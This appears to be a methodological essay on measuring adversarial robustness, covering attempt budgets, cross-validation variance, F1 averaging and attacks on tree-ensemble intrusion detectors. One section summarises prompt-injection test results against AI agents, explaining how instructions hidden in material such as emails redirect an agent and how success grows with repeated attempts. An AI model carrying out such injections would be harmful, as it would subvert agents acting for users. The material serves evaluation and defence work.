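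In *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026), success rates fell by 12 to 24 points when an attack needed ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. The entire fall came from the judge, since the rates for one verdict and ten were identical when the judge's temperature was zero. The result is therefore strong evidence of noisy scoring, but little evidence about whether successful attacks stop working. The test set also had only ten requests.

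### Published results at several attempt counts

Official testers and AI developers have begun to publish attackers' success rates for different numbers of attempts. Most of these results concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during its work, such as an email.

The *Technical Blog* of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes an early example from January 2025. CAISI tried five malicious tasks on an agent running Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the average success rate of the attacks rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% within 25. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, and VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 at up to 200. Anthropic gives figures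 for 1 and 15 attempts in two of the safety reports that accompany its models, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September.

The last column of this table applies 1−(1−p)^K to the single-attempt rate, as if every scenario were equally vulnerable.

| Model | Source | Attempts (K) | Success with one attempt | Success within K | Within K if all scenarios were alike |
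|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CAISI | 25 | 57% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 100 | 4.7% | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | VentureBeat | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic, July | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
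| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, September | 15 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, September | 15 | 0.07% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

In every row but the last, the reported figure is below the equal-chance figure, as expected when some scenarios are harder than others. For Opus 4.5, extrapolating from one attempt to a hundred would have predicted almost certain success for the attacker, but the attacks failed in more than a third of the scenarios.

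The last row is less informative. Anthropic rounds Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate to 0.1%, but the card lists five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and one more success would have raised the rate by a fifth. With so few successes, the curve is nearly a straight line and gives no information about the spread.

The two rows for Opus 5 show that allowing the same number of attempts does not make results from different tests comparable. The attack success rate within 15 attempts more than doubled between July and September, with no new version of the model. Between the two tests, the benchmark grew from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 stored attacks to 1,804. The later test also included the company's blocking classifiers, which could pass a request to an older model.

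Both system cards also describe tests in which an adaptive attacker gets 200 attempts at each scenario. Here Anthropic reports the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success, which are the two ends of the curve. In July's 14 computer-use scenarios, without added safeguards, the two measures disagree about whether extended reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8:

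| Claude Opus 4.8 | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|
| With extended reasoning | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
| Without it | 6.21% | 9 of 14 |

When the model used reasoning, attacks succeeded in more attempts but in fewer scenarios. The difference of two scenarios could easily be chance, so this illustrates how the order can reverse between the two measures and is not a finding about reasoning. For Opus 5 with reasoning, 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15, all in a single scenario. If the successes had been spread evenly, attacks would have succeeded in about nine scenarios.

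Anthropic calls this threat model "deliberately permissive". The attacker optimises against the test scenarios and makes many attempts. A real attacker usually does not know the target's exact setup and risks detection with every attempt, so the 200-attempt figures are best read as a stress test.

An attacker can also improve by developing better attacks. In a separate test, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which raised the success rate from 11% for the best existing attack to 81%. A curve of success rate by number of attempts describes repeated use of the attacks in the test, and a better attack would have a different curve.

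### The cost of logs and curves

The estimator needs the result of every attempt on every input. In the smart-home study, the 329,900 outcomes for each combination of classifier and feature set would fit into only about 41 kilobytes at one bit each. Collecting the results takes much more computation when each attempt is a long run by an AI agent, since 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios require 8,000 runs for a single configuration.

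Testers often save money by stopping at the first success on each input. If they record which attempt succeeded, a reader can still count how many inputs were broken within any smaller number of attempts, but the estimate is noisier because it uses only one ordering of the attempts. If they record only that the input was broken, a reader can't work out how the success rate rises with the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because existing logs were not detailed enough.

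A curve is also harder to use than a single number. Two classifiers' curves may cross, so the safer choice for a buyer depends on the attacker's budget of attempts. A researcher could exploit this by quoting the budget at which their own method looks best. Testers can guard against this by choosing the main budget before the test, justifying it from the threat model, and publishing the rest of the curve beside it. If the attacker has a private copy of the classifier, any particular budget is hard to justify, and the tester can only report how steeply the curve was still rising when the attempts ran out.

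## Whether perturbation iterations can stand in for cross-validation

Anthi and colleagues modelled the twenty perturbation iterations in their smart-home study on cross-validation, which also repeats a test and averages the scores. In tenfold cross-validation, the tester trains ten classifiers on ten overlapping samples and tests each one on packets it has not seen. Anthi and colleagues instead tested one trained classifier of each type on the same 16,495 attack packets twenty times, varying only the perturbed values.

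| | From fold to fold | From iteration to iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Training packets | change | stay the same |
| Trained classifier | changes | stays the same |
| Packets in the test | change | stay the same |
| Random alterations | none, if the data are unaltered | change |
| Network, devices and attack tools | stay the same | stay the same |

J48's confusion matrices under attack describe a single tree, although they are captioned "following 10-fold cross-validation" in the paper. The counts in each matrix show this, because they add up to 16,495 packets per class, the size of the separate test set.

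The twenty iterations mainly reduce noise, although their stated purpose was to avoid bias. The score from one random iteration is already an unbiased estimate of the iteration average. Reducing noise is still worthwhile, especially in small tests, and repeats are necessary for measuring the per-input worst case or the effect of an attempt budget. Anthi and colleagues ran cross-validation, but only on unaltered data.

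The 99.9% scores from that test are weak evidence about robustness. When several features each separate the classes almost perfectly, trees trained on different samples can rely on different features and still score 99.9%. One tree might depend on the "do not fragment" flag and another on packet length, and an attacker who sets the flag would fool only the first. The twenty iterations cannot show whether J48's 47.2-point loss is typical of J48 trees or specific to the one in the study. With almost 25,000 training packets per class, other samples might well have produced similar trees, but the published results don't show whether they would have.

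### Why a small spread can mislead

In the extreme case described earlier, the classifier always catches half of a network's malicious packets and never catches the other half. Repeated attacks on the same 200 packets give the same recall every time, so its standard deviation is zero. But other samples of 200 packets from the same network would contain different mixes of easy and hard packets, and recall would have a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points across samples.

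In general, let $p_i$ be the chance that the classifier catches packet i after a random alteration. If the n packets are a random sample and the classifier is fixed, the variance of average recall over K iterations is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{E[p_i(1-p_i)]}{K}\right]$$

More iterations shrink only the second term. The first term depends on how much packets differ in difficulty, and only more packets can reduce it. Neither term includes the effect of training the classifier on different data.

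Cross-validation also cannot show how a detector would do in another home, because it treats the packets as independent draws from a single population. Even within one home, packets from the same flood may be near-copies, and a random split puts some in the training data and others in the test data. Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, list such "twinning" among the pitfalls that matter more often than the choice of formula. The smart-home researchers recorded three weeks of benign traffic and three weeks of attacks, so they could have made the test harder by training on the first two weeks of each and testing on the third, and testing on a different home would have been harder still.

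### A design that separates the sources of variation

Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, separate three sources of variation in a benchmark score: the test data, the training data and the random choices inside the learning algorithm. An adversarial test adds a fourth, the random alterations. A nested design can measure them:

1. Split the original packets into folds, keeping packets from the same flood together.
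2. In each fold, train the classifier on the other folds. If training involves chance, as it does for a random forest, repeat it with several seeds.
3. Alter the held-out malicious packets K times and score every trained classifier on the results.

Let there be F folds, T seeds per fold and K iterations per seed, with fresh alterations for each trained classifier. If the folds were independent, the variance of the overall average would be

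$$\frac{\sigma_F^2}{F} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{FT} + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{FTK}$$

where the three variances on top describe differences between folds, between seeds within a fold, and between alterations of the same packets. The fold term combines the effects of training and test data, since both change together. Separating those two would require testing several classifiers on one common set of packets.

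Take a J48 tree, which has no seed, and suppose that weighted F1 under attack has a standard deviation of 3 points between folds and 0.5 between iterations. Ten folds with twenty iterations each give 200 scores. A tester who treats them as independent will divide a standard deviation of about 3 by the square root of 200 and report a standard error of about 0.2 points. The correct figure, still assuming independent folds, is

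$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{10} + \frac{0.5^2}{200}} = 0.95$$

The 200 scores provide about as much information as ten independent ones, because the twenty scores within each fold come from the same tree and the same set of packets. Raising the number of iterations from twenty to a thousand would leave the standard error at 0.95.

With only twenty scoring passes, attacking one tree twenty times would leave a standard error of 3 points, while attacking twenty trees once each, with separate training and test samples, would reduce it to 0.7. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found a similar advantage in deep learning. Randomizing more sources of variation at once brought a simpler estimate closer to the ideal one, while using 1/51 of the computation the ideal one needs. But a tester who wants the worst case for each input still needs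 to alter it repeatedly within each fold, and scoring a packet usually takes much less computation than training a classifier.

The nested design also changes what "worst" means. The lowest of the 200 scores would probably reflect an unusually fragile tree or a hard set of packets more than an unlucky alteration. It is better to calculate the chosen summary within each fold, then report its average and range across folds. A large range would be a sign to a defender that retraining the same kind of classifier could change its robustness.

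### Averaging F1-scores across folds

Accuracy has a convenient property. When folds are equal in size, the average of the fold accuracies equals the accuracy of all the predictions pooled together. F1-scores do not have this property. Forman and Scholz show the difference with a linear support vector machine from Weka, tested on 1,504 text records of which only 15 were positive:

| Fold | Positives | True positives | False positives | F1 |
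|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 38% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 50% |
| **Total** | 15 | 14 | 19 | |

The same predictions give different F1-scores depending on how the folds are combined. The mean of the four F1-scores is 69%. Pooling the counts gives 14 true positives, 19 false positives and one false negative, so F1 is 28/(28 + 19 + 1), or 58%. Averaging precision and recall over the folds and then computing F1 from the averages gives 73%.

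Another problem is that precision is undefined (zero divided by zero) in a fold where the classifier raises no alarms. In a second example from Forman and Scholz, the mean F1 was 67% when such a fold counted as zero and 89% when the software skipped it. The pooled F1 was 77%.

To find the best method, they simulated tenfold cross-validation a million times with a classifier whose true F1 they knew. Only pooling the counts was almost unbiased. Averaging the fold scores underestimated F1, since F1 falls more when a fold loses a true positive than it rises when a fold gains one. The errors were largest when positives were rare. In Weka 3.6.1, the Explorer interface pooled the counts, while the Experimenter averaged the fold scores.

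Balanced classes reduce the problem but do not remove it under attack. Suppose there are two equal folds with no false alarms, and the tree in one fold catches 90% of altered packets while the tree in the other catches 10%. Averaging their weighted F1 scores of 95.0% and 43.6% gives 69.3%. Pooling their predictions gives a recall of 50% and a weighted F1 of 73.3%.

Pooling is harder to justify here than in the simulation, where every fold had the same underlying performance. The mean of 69.3% is the expected score of a defender who deploys one of the two trees at random. The pooled 73.3% is the score of a defender who runs both, each on half of the traffic. A tester should say which method they used and publish the counts for each fold. For recall, the two methods give the same result if every fold has the same number of malicious packets.

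### The uncertainty of a cross-validated score

The calculation for 200 scores assumed that folds are independent, but they are not. In tenfold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight of their nine parts, and each packet in one classifier's test set is also in the training sets of the other nine.

For a measure such as the error rate, the effect on the variance is easy to write down. Let there be n packets with m in each fold. Let σ² be the variance of a single packet's error, ω the covariance between errors in the same fold, and γ the covariance between errors in different folds. Every packet shares its fold with m−1 others and has n−m packets outside it, so the variance of the overall error rate is

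$$\frac{\sigma^2 + (m-1)\,\omega + (n-m)\,\gamma}{n}$$

Even very small covariances matter because there are so many pairs of errors. With 1,000 packets and an error rate of 50%, σ² is 0.25. If the covariances ω and γ are both 0.0005, the correlation between two errors is only 0.002, yet the variance of the estimated error rate triples and its standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points.

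A tester with only one dataset cannot detect a covariance shared by all the errors, because it pushes them up or down together, which looks exactly like a higher or lower true error rate. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of the variance is unbiased for every data distribution. They also found that estimates that ignore the correlations can be far too small. The theorem still allows estimates that are slightly biased or that rely on extra assumptions.

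Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, had already proposed a practical correction for a related procedure, in which the tester makes J independent random splits with $n_1$ training and $n_2$ test records each. If ρ is the correlation between the scores of two splits and S² is the variance observed among the J scores, the average score has an expected variance of

$$\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right) S^2$$

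The usual formula includes only the 1/J term. Since ρ is unknown, Nadeau and Bengio approximate it by pretending that a record's error does not depend on the training set. Two splits are then correlated only because their test sets overlap, so ρ equals $n_2/(n_1+n_2)$ and the extra term becomes $n_2/n_1$.

The smart-home study used a 60/40 split, so $n_2/n_1$ is two-thirds. Ten repetitions of that split with a standard deviation of 3 points would give a usual standard error of 0.95 points and a corrected one of 2.6. Even with unlimited splits, the corrected standard error would stay above 2.4 points because all the splits reuse one dataset.

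Nadeau and Bengio expected their approximation to suit support vector machines, whose boundaries change little when the training data change slightly. They were less confident about decision trees, which can change greatly when the data change slightly. The correction could therefore be too large or too small for J48. It also applies less directly to ordinary tenfold cross-validation, in which the test sets never overlap. The documentation for Weka's *Class PairedCorrectedTTester* describes a version for comparing two classifiers, so users of the study's software can apply the correction without writing code.

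With 20% of the data in each test set, Nadeau and Bengio's approximation implies that there is little to gain beyond five splits. In more recent experiments by Eve and colleagues, the benefit kept growing, and twenty splits could reduce the noise from limited test data as much as a test set more than ten times as large. This gain does not account for differences in quality among the trained models.

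O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, explain that random splits add noise because they test some records more often than others by chance, whereas k-fold cross-validation tests every record equally often. Their formula covers measures that average over records or pairs of records. F1 is not such an average, so a tester cannot take an interval for it directly from this theory.

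### One detector or a type of detector

Cross-validation may also estimate a different error from the one the tester wants to know. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression it estimates the average error of models fitted to other samples from the same population, rather than the error of the model fitted to the data at hand. The usual confidence intervals can also miss the true error far more often than they should. Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation, which repeats cross-validation on parts of the data to measure its variability. The resulting intervals were about right in many of their examples, but the method requires a great many model fits. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) is an attempt to reduce this computation.

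This is a better defence of the smart-home design than its resemblance to cross-validation. A household that has installed a particular J48 tree wants to know how that tree will perform, not how J48 trees perform on average. To find out, the tester should keep the tree fixed and attack it repeatedly, using as many fresh packets as possible. But a claim that J48 is less robust than a random forest compares types of classifier, so it needs results from several training samples. Anthi and colleagues draw conclusions about types of classifier from a design suited to testing a particular one.

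### Retraining on the worst iteration

The study's adversarial training raises a related problem, because the 1,650 altered packets that the researchers added to each training set came from the test data. The remaining iterations, used for testing, contained new alterations of the same 16,495 packets. A tenth of the packets in those tests therefore already had an altered version in the training data.

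The twins also shared the features that the attack did not change, including the TCP sequence number and window size, so a classifier could have learned to recognise a packet by them. This is leakage, in which information from the test reaches the classifier during training and makes its score too high.

Based on the published scores, these exact twins could have raised recall on the attacks by at most about 0.2 points over the rate for packets without twins. The retrained SVM had a weighted recall of 99.1% against the seven-feature attack, the lowest of the four. Even if it labelled every benign packet correctly, it must have caught at least 98.2% of the altered attacks. In the worst case, it caught every twinned packet only because of the leak, but it must still have caught 98.0% of the other altered packets to reach 98.2% overall.

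Near-copies are a more serious possibility. If the floods consisted of very similar packets, the 1,650 additions may have resembled many of the remaining 14,845 as well, and the limit would not apply. The original random split has the same weakness, which could also have inflated the 99.9% scores before the attack.

Choosing the worst iteration by its test score also misuses test data, though it probably made little difference, because the iterations differed by no more than chance would explain. It would matter more in a study that chose among different attacks or settings.

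The retrained SVM also has a remaining weakness that its high scores don't show. When only the "do not fragment" flag was random, its weighted F1 was 94.0%, up from 73.4% before retraining. It scored 99.9% against several other alterations with the same benign packets, so false alarms were rare and nearly all of its errors with the random flag must have been missed attacks. Its weighted recall was also 94.0%, which means it missed about 12% of attacks. If one value of the flag caused the misses, as it appeared to before retraining, an attacker who always used that value would get about 24% of attack packets past the SVM, and weighted F1 would fall to about 88%.

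A clean version of the experiment would separate the packets before altering any of them:

1. Divide the original packets into training, validation and test sets, keeping each flood or recording session in one set.
2. Train the classifier on the unaltered training set.
3. Draw twenty sets of alteration rules or values, apply them to the validation packets and find the most damaging set.
4. Apply that set's rules or values to packets from the training set, add the results to the training data and retrain.
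5. Alter the test packets with new random draws and score the retrained classifier once.

If the twenty sets differ only in independent random draws for each packet, the tester can skip step 3, because it would select among chance differences. The step is useful when the sets differ in something the tester can reproduce, such as which features change or by how much.

The tester can also measure uncertainty by running all five steps inside an outer cross-validation, in which each fold serves once as the test set. Eve and colleagues treat tuning and selection as legitimate parts of a learning procedure, provided that both use only data from the training side of the split. The scores on the outer folds then reflect the performance of the whole procedure, including any harm from choosing a misleading iteration.

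Two controls would show where an improvement comes from. The first is to retrain with 1,650 altered packets from an ordinary iteration, which tests whether choosing the worst iteration helps. The second needs no retraining. It uses the original study's records to compare the detection rate on the 1,650 packets whose twins entered the training set with the rate on the other 14,845. A clear difference would be evidence of leakage through exact twins, while equal rates would leave near-copies as the main concern.

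## Whether the choice of summary changes which classifier looks most robust

In the smart-home study, the iteration average and the worst iteration put the four classifiers in the same order. Under the seven-feature attack, the Bayesian network scores highest, followed by the random forest, the SVM and J48. The choice of summary could not realistically have changed this order, because the averages of adjacent classifiers differ by 9.5 to 15 points and no classifier's worst iteration is more than about half a point below its average.

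The choice of altered features matters far more, as the iteration averages from Anthi and colleagues show:

| Altered feature | Highest weighted F1 | Lowest weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All except tcp.time_delta | Bayesian network, 89.3 | J48, 52.7 |
| ip.flags.df | Bayesian network, 99.5 | J48, 73.3 (SVM, 73.4) |
| ip.ttl | the other three, 99.9 | J48, 68.2 |
| ip.flags.mf | the other three, 99.9 | SVM, 89.3 |
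| len | SVM, 99.9 | Bayesian network, 96.6 |

The Bayesian network ranks first against the seven-feature attack but last when only packet length changes. Someone who tested only changes to packet length would have recommended the SVM, which loses 32 points to the seven-feature attack. The random forest is the only classifier that never ranks last. But the seven-feature attack did the most damage to every classifier, so the headline ranking also holds against an attacker who can choose any of the nine feature sets.

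Scoring each classifier on the worst alteration of each input could change the ranking. If the attacker sets the "do not fragment" flag on every packet, the SVM and J48 both fall to about 33%, so the SVM leads J48 by 15 points only when the alterations are random. The published scores don't show whether the Bayesian network would stay ahead of the random forest in the worst case.

Such a reversal can happen easily. Suppose one detector always misses the same 30% of attack packets, and another has an independent 20% chance of missing any packet on each try. The second has a lower miss rate on the iteration average and, in a large test, on the worst iteration. But after two tries it has missed 36% of packets at least once, and after twenty it has missed 99%, while the first is still at 30%. The ranking therefore reverses at the second try, much as two jailbreak methods swapped places when their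 budgets changed.

### Comparing each classifier's own worst iteration

Each smart-home classifier had its lowest score in a different iteration. The four worst scores therefore come from four different sets of altered packets, which makes the comparison unpaired.

Pairing removes some of the luck. When two classifiers label the same packets, an unusually easy set tends to raise both scores and leave the difference between them about the same. If the scores have standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$ and a correlation of ρ across iterations, the variance of the difference in one iteration is

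$$s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B$$

If two classifiers' scores each have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2.8 points when the scores are uncorrelated and 1.3 when ρ is 0.8. Subtracting one classifier's lowest score from the other's loses this reduction in variation. It can also hide a consistent result, because a classifier that scores higher in nineteen of twenty iterations can still have the lower minimum. It is certain to have the higher minimum only if it scores higher in all twenty.

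Selection also penalises the more variable classifier. Under the normal approximation used earlier, the expected difference between two worst scores is

$$(\mu_A - \mu_B) - c(K)\,(s_A - s_B)$$

Suppose two classifiers have the same true average score, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 3 points. With twenty iterations, their worst scores should be about 0.9 and 5.6 points below that average, so the steadier classifier appears 4.7 points more robust by worst score. Its expected worst score would still be higher if its true average were 4 points lower.

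Unequal numbers of iterations have the same effect. If both classifiers have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the tester runs one five times and the other a hundred times, their expected worst scores differ by about 4 points. Choosing the worst training seed as well would penalise a random forest but not an unpruned J48 tree, which has no seed to vary.

The expected penalties for the four classifiers in the smart-home study were between 0.3 and 0.5 points, too small to change their ranking. They would matter in a test with a few hundred packets and closely matched classifiers.

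The penalty sometimes reflects a real weakness. Suppose two detectors each catch half of 200 altered packets. The first flips a coin each time a packet arrives, while the second always misses the same half. Only the first has a gap between its average and its worst iteration, about 4 points, and it is weaker against an attacker who can retry. But the gap greatly understates the difference, because twenty tries would get almost every packet past the first detector and only half past the second.

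### A ranking that changed after 10,000 restarts

In an older experiment with image classifiers, a published ranking changed with the number of tries. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested defences for classifiers of handwritten digits. One defence, logit squeezing, keeps the classifier's raw outputs small, and another, adversarial logit pairing, trains the classifier to give similar raw outputs for an image and its altered version. The researchers also tested adversarial training, with altered images making up either half or all of the training data.

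The attack followed the gradient for 200 fixed-size steps. One test used a single random start per image, and another used 10,000, with the result taken from the most harmful starts.

| Defence | Accuracy, 1 start | Accuracy, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Pairing alone | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Half adversarial training, with pairing | 95.3% | 89.9% |
| Half adversarial training | 93.1% | 88.2% |
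| Full adversarial training, with pairing | 93.8% | 85.7% |
| Full adversarial training | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The same classifier ranked first with one start and with 10,000, but full adversarial training with pairing fell from joint second to fifth. Its 0.7-point lead over half adversarial training with one start became a 2.5-point deficit with 10,000.

For logit squeezing, the worst single restart would have shown a much smaller drop. The lowest of 10,000 scores on a set of 1,000 images should by chance be roughly 33%, about 6 points below the average. The score falls to 5.0% only when the tester takes the worst result for each image.

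Mosbach and colleagues used 1,000 randomly drawn images, so the reversal depends on only a few of them. The lead of 0.7 points is seven images, and the deficit of 2.5 points is 25. If the two results came from separate samples, differences at least that large would arise by chance about 53% and 10% of the time, so neither ranking is reliable.

There is better evidence that restarts hurt one defence more than the other. With restarts, the attack fooled the model given full adversarial training with pairing on 81 more images, and the model given half adversarial training on 49 more. By the same rough calculation, the probability of a difference that large arising by chance is about 0.004. However, this pair drew attention because its ranking reversed, and the study's eight models form 28 pairs. A strict correction for 28 comparisons would require a probability below 0.0018.

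The same pair also swapped order on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, going from 8.1% against 8.0% to 6.4% against 7.3% after 100 starts. Those margins are one image and nine images, so the repetition gives the finding only a little support.

Changing the attack's settings changed the ranking more than adding restarts did. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, a model released by the inventors of logit pairing was the most robust of nine under the default attack, with 31.8% accuracy. When the attack used more and larger steps but still one start, the model's accuracy fell to 10.0%, a drop too large for sampling error to explain, and it ranked fifth.

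### How to attack a tree ensemble

Attack strength is a particular problem when the comparison includes decision trees. Trees have no usable gradient, so testers often attack them with samples made against a neural network, as Anthi and colleagues did in their industrial control study. The result depends partly on how closely the network resembles the trees, so a tree can look robust because the samples were made against a network that differs from it.

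A tester can attack a decision tree directly. The tree divides the space of possible inputs into boxes, one for each leaf, and every input in a box gets the same label. To attack a single J48 tree, the tester can check each leaf labelled benign to see whether the permitted alterations can move the packet into its box. If they can't move it into any of these boxes, the packet cannot evade the tree under that threat model.

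A forest is harder because its label depends on a combination of leaves, one from each tree. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, expressed this as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Yes-or-no variables record the outcome of each branch test, and constraints keep the outcomes consistent with one another, select one leaf per tree and require the combined output to be wrong. The solver then finds the smallest alteration that meets the constraints. This method is exact but can be very slow, so they also developed a faster one that does not guarantee the smallest alteration.

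In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) search through combinations of leaves. Their attack starts from an altered input that already fools the ensemble. It checks valid combinations that differ from the current one in a single tree's leaf, moves to the one closest to the original input that still fools the ensemble, and repeats until no such move brings it closer. The attack runs from 20 random starting points and keeps the result closest to the original input.

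Researchers compared several attacks on an ensemble of boosted trees trained on handwritten digits. For each attack, they averaged the largest change to any pixel over the test images, so a stronger attack has a lower average.

| Attack | Average change, as a multiple of the exact minimum |
|---|---|
| Exact solver | 1 |
| Leaf-combination search | 2.1 |
| Cube (random changes to a few pixels at a time) | 4.0 |
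| HopSkipJump (uses only the predicted label) | 8.4 |
| SignOPT (uses only the predicted label) | 13.9 |

The exact solver took 375 seconds per image, compared with 0.24 for the leaf-combination search. The gap between weak and exact attacks depends on the data. On a small breast-cancer dataset, SignOPT's changes were only about 16% larger than necessary.

A weak attack can also reverse a ranking. One attack in the comparison, RBA-Appr, searches for adversarial samples around training examples from the opposite class. On the digits, it needed an average change of 0.983 to fool the ordinary ensemble and 0.690 to fool one trained to be robust, on a scale where 1 is the full range of a pixel, so the ordinary ensemble looked more robust. The exact minimums were 0.014 and 0.270, which means the ordinary ensemble could be fooled with a change about one-nineteenth the size needed to fool the robust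 one.

Distance poorly describes what an attacker can do to a packet, since a flag has only two values and some features cannot change. Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, let the user set a rule for each feature, such as "can only increase" or "cannot change", and specify that only malicious inputs can be altered. Testing thousands of packets may also take less time than the time for one packet suggests. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes how attacks on one ensemble tend to alter the same small set of features, which can be used to speed up later attacks.

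### Rankings of tree models in recent tests

*Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (2022) reported that a random forest kept more than 99% accuracy on altered traffic from household devices, while many altered samples evaded a neural network. The paper suggested that tree-based methods might be inherently more robust on such traffic. Silva and colleagues later tested the same attack method, A2PM, on a CatBoost detector, which is also tree-based, and its accuracy fell from 99.3% to 11.3%. The model and data were different, so the earlier result for the random forest may well hold, but it does not extend to tree-based methods in general.

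More recently, Rajhans and Khawarey attacked two kinds of tree ensemble, random forests and XGBoost, on four security datasets. The table shows accuracy averaged over a range of attack strengths, with the random forest first and XGBoost second. The last two columns summarise the three attacks.

| Dataset | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump | Mean of the three | Lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
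| Phishing | 0.915 / 0.980 | 0.793 / 0.362 | 0.805 / 0.653 | 0.838 / 0.665 | 0.793 / 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.806 / 0.886 | 0.184 / 0.299 | 0.844 / 0.806 | 0.611 / 0.664 | 0.184 / 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.679 / 0.973 | 0.482 / 0.460 | 0.517 / 0.516 | 0.559 / 0.650 | 0.482 / 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.654 / 0.997 | 0.492 / 0.438 | 0.619 / 0.894 | 0.588 / 0.776 | 0.492 / 0.438 |

On the last two datasets, XGBoost has the higher mean and the random forest has the higher minimum. XGBoost's lead in the mean comes mostly from ZOO, which barely works on it. The forest's leads in the minimum are only 0.022 and 0.054, based on 300 test inputs, so they could be due to chance. XGBoost's clear lead therefore seems to disappear under the strongest attack, but there isn't enough evidence to conclude that the forest is better.

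Giving every attack the same number of queries would not have solved this problem. On the phishing data, Square Attack did far more damage than ZOO, even though it was allowed only 150 queries per input at each attack strength and ZOO was allowed 980.

Borrowed samples can be stronger or weaker than a direct attack. Djilani and colleagues tried both on the same two kinds of ensemble. These are the shares of positive cases that each one still labelled correctly:

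| Data | Source of the altered samples | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit applications | direct search | 27.5% | 10.3% |
| Credit applications | strongest borrowed from a neural network | 6.5% | 10.2% |
| Phishing addresses | direct search | 48.3% | 16.3% |
| Phishing addresses | strongest borrowed from a neural network | 76.3% | 46.6% |

On credit applications, the random forest looks more robust than the other model under direct search but less robust under the borrowed samples. The direct search missed many alterations that would have worked, so it overstated the forest's robustness by at least 21 points. On phishing addresses, the borrowed samples were much weaker, and using them alone would have overstated both models' scores by about 30 points.

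In the intensive-care data, XGBoost still caught more positive cases than the random forest under direct attack (35.7% against 11.0%), but it also had the larger robustness loss. Its rate fell 44.7 points from 80.4%, while the forest's fell 38.3 points from 49.3%. A hospital would presumably care more about the cases it still catches than about the size of the drop. The two measures give the same ranking in the smart-home study, where all four classifiers started at 99.9%.

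Adversarial training can also change the ranking of classifiers. On Rajhans and Khawarey's phishing data, it raised XGBoost's score under Square Attack from 0.372 to 0.755 and lowered the random forest's from 0.769 to 0.720. In the smart-home study, J48 was 15 points behind the SVM before retraining and 0.4 points ahead afterwards.

Some attacks succeed too often for success rate alone to rank classifiers. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs only the predicted labels and changes the most influential features first. The paper reports success rates consistently above 90% on models ranging from classical classifiers to language models. When an attack succeeds on nearly every input, the size of the change or the number of queries it needs distinguishes the models better.

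### A fair comparison

To compare classifiers on the same altered traffic, a tester should draw the alterations once, without using any of the classifiers, and give every classifier the resulting packets. Samples made against one classifier would put it at a disadvantage. In Djilani and colleagues' phishing results, the random forest scored 48.3% and XGBoost 63.0% on samples made against the forest. On samples made against XGBoost, the forest scored 78.8% and XGBoost 16.3%.

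A claim about security needs a different test, because a real attacker will adapt to the classifier they face. The tester should attack each classifier with a method that suits it, under the same rules about valid alterations and with the same attempt budget. Equal budgets do not guarantee equally strong attacks, so the tester should raise the budget until the scores stop falling. The tester can also try the samples made against each classifier on all the others. This takes little extra work, and on the credit data it would have cut the random forest's score from 27.5% to 6.5% or less.

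The tester might not need a search for the smart-home classifiers. For J48, it is enough to check each leaf of the tree. Weka's default SVM adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so the tester can choose the most damaging permitted value of each feature independently. The same method works for the Bayesian network if it reduces to naive Bayes, as in the example in Weka's manual. Only the random forest needs the slower solver. The tester could then find the exact worst case for each input to all four classifiers, provided they exclude combinations of values that would break the attack.

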